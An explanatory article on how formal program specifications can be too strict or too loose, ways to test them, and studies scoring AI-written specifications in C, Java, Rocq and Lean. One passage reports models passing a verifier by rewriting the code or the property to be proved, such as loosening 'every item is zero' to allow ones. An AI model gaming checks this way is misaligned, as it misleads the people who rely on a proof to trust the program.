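People have to check the specification itself to catch gaps like the one that let the database keep only seeds. A proof can't complete this check because it can compare only formal statements. Someone would first have to write the intention out formally, which would produce a second specification that may have its own errors. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right. People can still test a specification for mistakes, much as they test a program.

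### Too strict or too loose

A specification can reject good answers or accept bad ones. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is "the output is in ascending order" and the input is [3, 1, 2].

| Output | In ascending order? | A rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| [ ] (the empty list) | Yes | No |
| [7] | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 2] | No | Yes |

An empty list or a list with one number passes because it has no two numbers out of order. Adding "and is a rearrangement of the input" to the specification rules out both and leaves [1, 2, 3] as the only acceptable output.

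A small change, requiring each number to be greater than the one before it, makes the specification too strict. [1, 2, 3] still passes, but for the input [2, 1, 2], no output passes, not even the correct answer, [1, 2, 2]. Someone trying to prove a sorting program correct would find this error. They wouldn't find the error in the loose version the same way, because even a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

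Program specifications usually have two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs the program must handle, and the *postcondition* describes what the output must be. Either part can be too strict or too loose. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input qualifies, and every program meets the specification.

### Ways to find mistakes

The simplest method is to test the specification on inputs whose right answers people already know. The input [2, 1, 2] exposes the strict version of the sorting rule, but [3, 1, 2] doesn't, so the method depends on which inputs people choose. It also can't detect that a specification is too loose, since one that accepts every answer accepts all the right ones.

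People test whether a specification is too loose by changing right answers into wrong ones and checking that it rejects them. Lahiri gives the example of a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it accepts the empty list whatever the inputs are. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. The specification correctly rejects wrong answers with an extra item, such as [1, 2, 3] or [2, 3, 3]. Only a wrong answer with an item missing, such as [2], reveals the problem. The test works only if the wrong answers include the kinds of mistakes that people and AI make.

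Another way to check a specification is to try to prove consequences that should follow from it. A sorted list should be as long as the original, but a specification that says only "the output is in ascending order" doesn't imply this, and the failed proof points to the missing condition. This method catches an omission only if someone thinks to test a consequence that depends on it. A contradictory specification would pass every such test, because everything follows from a contradiction, so it also helps to prove that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output.

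Two people or AI systems can also formalize the same requirement separately and try to prove that their versions agree. Donaldson's group made a broader comparison for SPIR-V, a low-level language for graphics chips. Its rules on control flow had long confused users. The group compared a formal model of the rules with the official text, several test suites, a validation tool and the judgement of engineers at Google. Each disagreement revealed a fault in at least one of them, and the official specification now uses the group's simpler rules. Comparing versions can't reveal a mistake they all share, and a disagreement may only mean that the requirement has two reasonable readings.

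Translating a specification back into plain language lets people who can't read logic compare it with what they wanted. But a translator who guesses the specification's purpose may correct a mistake in it without noticing. For example, a translator could easily render GPT-4's specification as "the result contains the elements common to both lists", which is what the author wanted but not what the formula requires.

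Experts who read the formula itself avoid that risk and can notice a missing requirement that no test covers. Buzzard's comparison of Lean statements with the theorems in papers relies on this kind of reading. But experts also miss errors. In the collection that included the common-elements example, automated checks found three wrong ratings and two inconsistent specifications that the reviewers had overlooked.

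### Scores from 1% to 99%

Several experiments have measured how well AI writes specifications. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 630 C programs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 303 C functions. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and two older tools on 782 Java methods.

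Two other groups used problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for 164 exercises. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the 161 exercises in *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming in Lean, to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

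| Study | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A verifier proved a given property, and the AI had not altered the code or the property | 0.3–35% on the first try |
| Fan and colleagues | A verifier accepted the function with the AI's annotations | 31.4% |
| Misu and colleagues | A specification that a verifier had accepted also did well on tests for strictness and looseness | 35.6% |
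| Yang and colleagues | An AI proved that the specification accepts every known right answer and could not prove that it accepts a wrong one | 1.2–28% |
| Sosso and colleagues | An agent proved the specification equivalent to a human-written one | Up to 41.6% |
| Sosso and colleagues | An agent judged the specification a reasonable reading of the exercise | Up to 98.8% |

The last two rows cover specifications by the same model for the same exercises, so changing only the definition of success can more than double a score.

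### Why the scores differ

In the C studies, "writing a specification" mostly meant helping a verifier. Xu and colleagues supplied the property to be proved, and the AI had to add facts the verifier needed, such as loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. If a loop invariant is wrong, the proof fails.

VeriFast, the verifier in Fan and colleagues' study, needs many supporting annotations. The study's example, which adds an item to the end of a list, has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotations. The models got only 31.4% of functions through the verifier, but 92% of their preconditions and postconditions kept or strengthened the behaviour they were given. In a sample of failed functions, 94% of the errors concerned VeriFast's syntax or its way of tracking memory, and 6% were logical. So the models usually captured what a function should do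 but often failed to write annotations that VeriFast could verify.

When the behaviour was described in English, 83% of the preconditions and postconditions kept or strengthened it, compared with 97% when the input was formal. The raters checking the results also had trouble with English, and initially disagreed more than 275 times over the 909 outputs from English descriptions.

A verifier's approval can also provide almost no evidence that a program does what was intended. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. When they tested the specifications on right answers and deliberately wrong ones, only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the right answers and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. For a method that swaps upper and lower case, the verifier accepted a specification that allowed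 "a" to become any capital letter. The specification's precondition also excluded "+", which the method correctly leaves unchanged.

Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use AI, had the highest acceptance rate in this study, 94% on one of the two benchmarks. But only 2% of its results on that benchmark passed Misu and colleagues' test. Houdini guesses many conditions and discards those the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate until no input satisfies them all. The test itself is only a rough guide, since it matched the judgement of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

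Some models passed the verifier by altering the code or the property they were supposed to prove. In one case from Xu and colleagues, the AI had to prove that every item in an array was zero, and it rewrote the property to allow ones as well. Excluding such answers lowered the success rate by about 20% on average.

The low scores in Yang and colleagues' study have a different cause. Their method requires an AI to prove that the specification accepts each known right answer. When they tested their own carefully reviewed specifications this way, the best AI prover succeeded on only 30.5%. The top model's 28% was close to the human experts' score, so most failures probably reflect the prover. However, 22% of that model's specifications didn't compile, and those failures were certainly due to the specifications themselves. The test for looseness was also fairly weak, because it accepted the AI's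 judgment that a specification rejected a wrong answer without requiring a proof.

### When the human version is wrong

CLEVER counts a specification as correct only if someone can prove it equivalent to a hidden version written by a person. Claude met that standard on 67 of the 161 exercises over three runs. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the human versions, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding.

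Many errors were slips in using Lean. The most common was writing "and" where the author needed "if ... then". For example, the rule "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item" becomes "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest item". That statement is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification.

Another 13 human versions were sound, but Claude had chosen a different reasonable reading of the exercise. Asking Claude to write up to four readings of each exercise recovered few of the missing matches. CLEVER's equivalence test also has a flaw. It treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one meets the other, so two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent however different they are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

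The 98.8% figure includes answers that differed from the human version but seemed reasonable to the agent comparing them. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, but the benchmark's developers confirmed only that their own specifications had faults, not that Claude's were valid. The 80 exercises with sound human versions offer a fairer comparison. The agents judged Claude's specifications valid for 78 of these, and 65 were proved equivalent to the human versions, so Claude's true success rate on them is probably between 81% and 98%.

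Stronger models and better tools account for much of the improvement since 2025. In the original CLEVER tests, which used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the best systems completed one of the 161 exercises from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 by the same criterion, though it had more time. Yang and colleagues' models had three attempts at each proof, while Sosso and colleagues' agents could search Lean's library and revise their work repeatedly.

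Success rates also depend on how difficult the program is. In the VeriFast study, the success rate was 51% on simpler functions and 11% on functions with loops. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models in Xu and colleagues' study, solved 90% of the older programs with 32 tries at each, but only 47.5% of the newer ones. The newer programs were generally more complex and less likely to have been in the model's training data.

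None of these studies asked AI to specify a large system from requirements like those a customer would write. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes a test of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on CLEVER's exercises, but the test lacked data in the format needed to check how the model's specifications behaved.

### Finding out what the user wants

Lahiri calls for a research programme on *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications a machine can check. He distinguishes this from autoformalization, which starts from a complete statement. A user's request is usually incomplete, so part of the work is finding out what is missing.

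His example is "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or to remove every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Reading the code wouldn't help someone who hadn't noticed the ambiguity, but a single example would settle it.

A system called TiCoder looks for such examples by writing several candidate programs and finding inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user whether a particular output is right. Answering a few of these questions takes far less effort than reading a formal specification. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, though the sample was small and the tasks were benchmark exercises.

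Not every program needs a full specification. Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from a few tests, to checks that run with the program, to logical statements that a verifier proves for every input, and finally to specialized languages in which the specification is detailed enough to generate the program. He reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, which is useful for an automatic check.

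Better feedback can improve the specifications AI writes. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents the results of tests that checked whether their specifications were too strict or too loose, then scored the final versions on separate tests. The share of tasks on which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. Claude Code's gains were smaller, and fewer of its specifications passed the verifier, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove within a limited number of attempts.

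Lahiri lists seven open problems, including how to specify programs that run several tasks at once, how to formalize a change to existing software, and how to decide which questions are worth a user's time. The last may be the hardest to automate for a large program, since TiCoder finds its questions by generating many complete versions of the code.

### One misunderstanding, repeated

If an AI system misreads a request, it may write the wrong specification, a program that meets it and a valid proof that the program does so. For example, a user who asks it to "remove duplicates" from a list may want every number that appears more than once removed entirely, but the system could write and prove correct a program that keeps one copy of each. Donaldson urges special care before letting AI write both specifications and proofs.

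Sosso and colleagues' results give some idea of how often, on small exercises, a program is proved correct against a faulty specification. GPT-5.4 proved a program correct against its own specification for 153 of the 157 exercises that were possible to complete. In 142 of them, the specification also counted as valid. In the other 11, the proof was sound, but either the specification was wrong or the agents couldn't settle whether it was valid.

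Proving a program correct doesn't reliably expose errors in its specification. When Claude worked from human-written specifications, it reported a fault in 44 of the ones with errors, but for another 34 it proved a program correct without reporting a fault. Comparing separate specifications exposed far more of the errors.

A second AI model may not be independent enough for that comparison. Suppose two models each misread 5% of requests, and half of each model's mistakes come from wording that misleads both in the same way. They will share a mistake on about 2.5% of requests, ten times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

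Claude found errors in the human-written material for 81 exercises, and GPT-5.4, Kimi or both found fault with 77 of those exercises. This is good evidence that different models can catch people's slips, but not that they can catch one another's misunderstandings. People and AI also seem to make different mistakes. Most of the faulty human versions had slips in Lean notation, while Claude's errors were mostly missing requirements. Comparing a person's version with an AI's may therefore reveal more errors than comparing two AI versions.

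TiCoder's questions have the same weakness as a second model. If every candidate program keeps one copy of each number, their outputs match and TiCoder finds no difference to ask the user about. The user can avoid this by writing a few examples before seeing any of the AI's work. For "remove duplicates", writing that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4] would expose the mistake.
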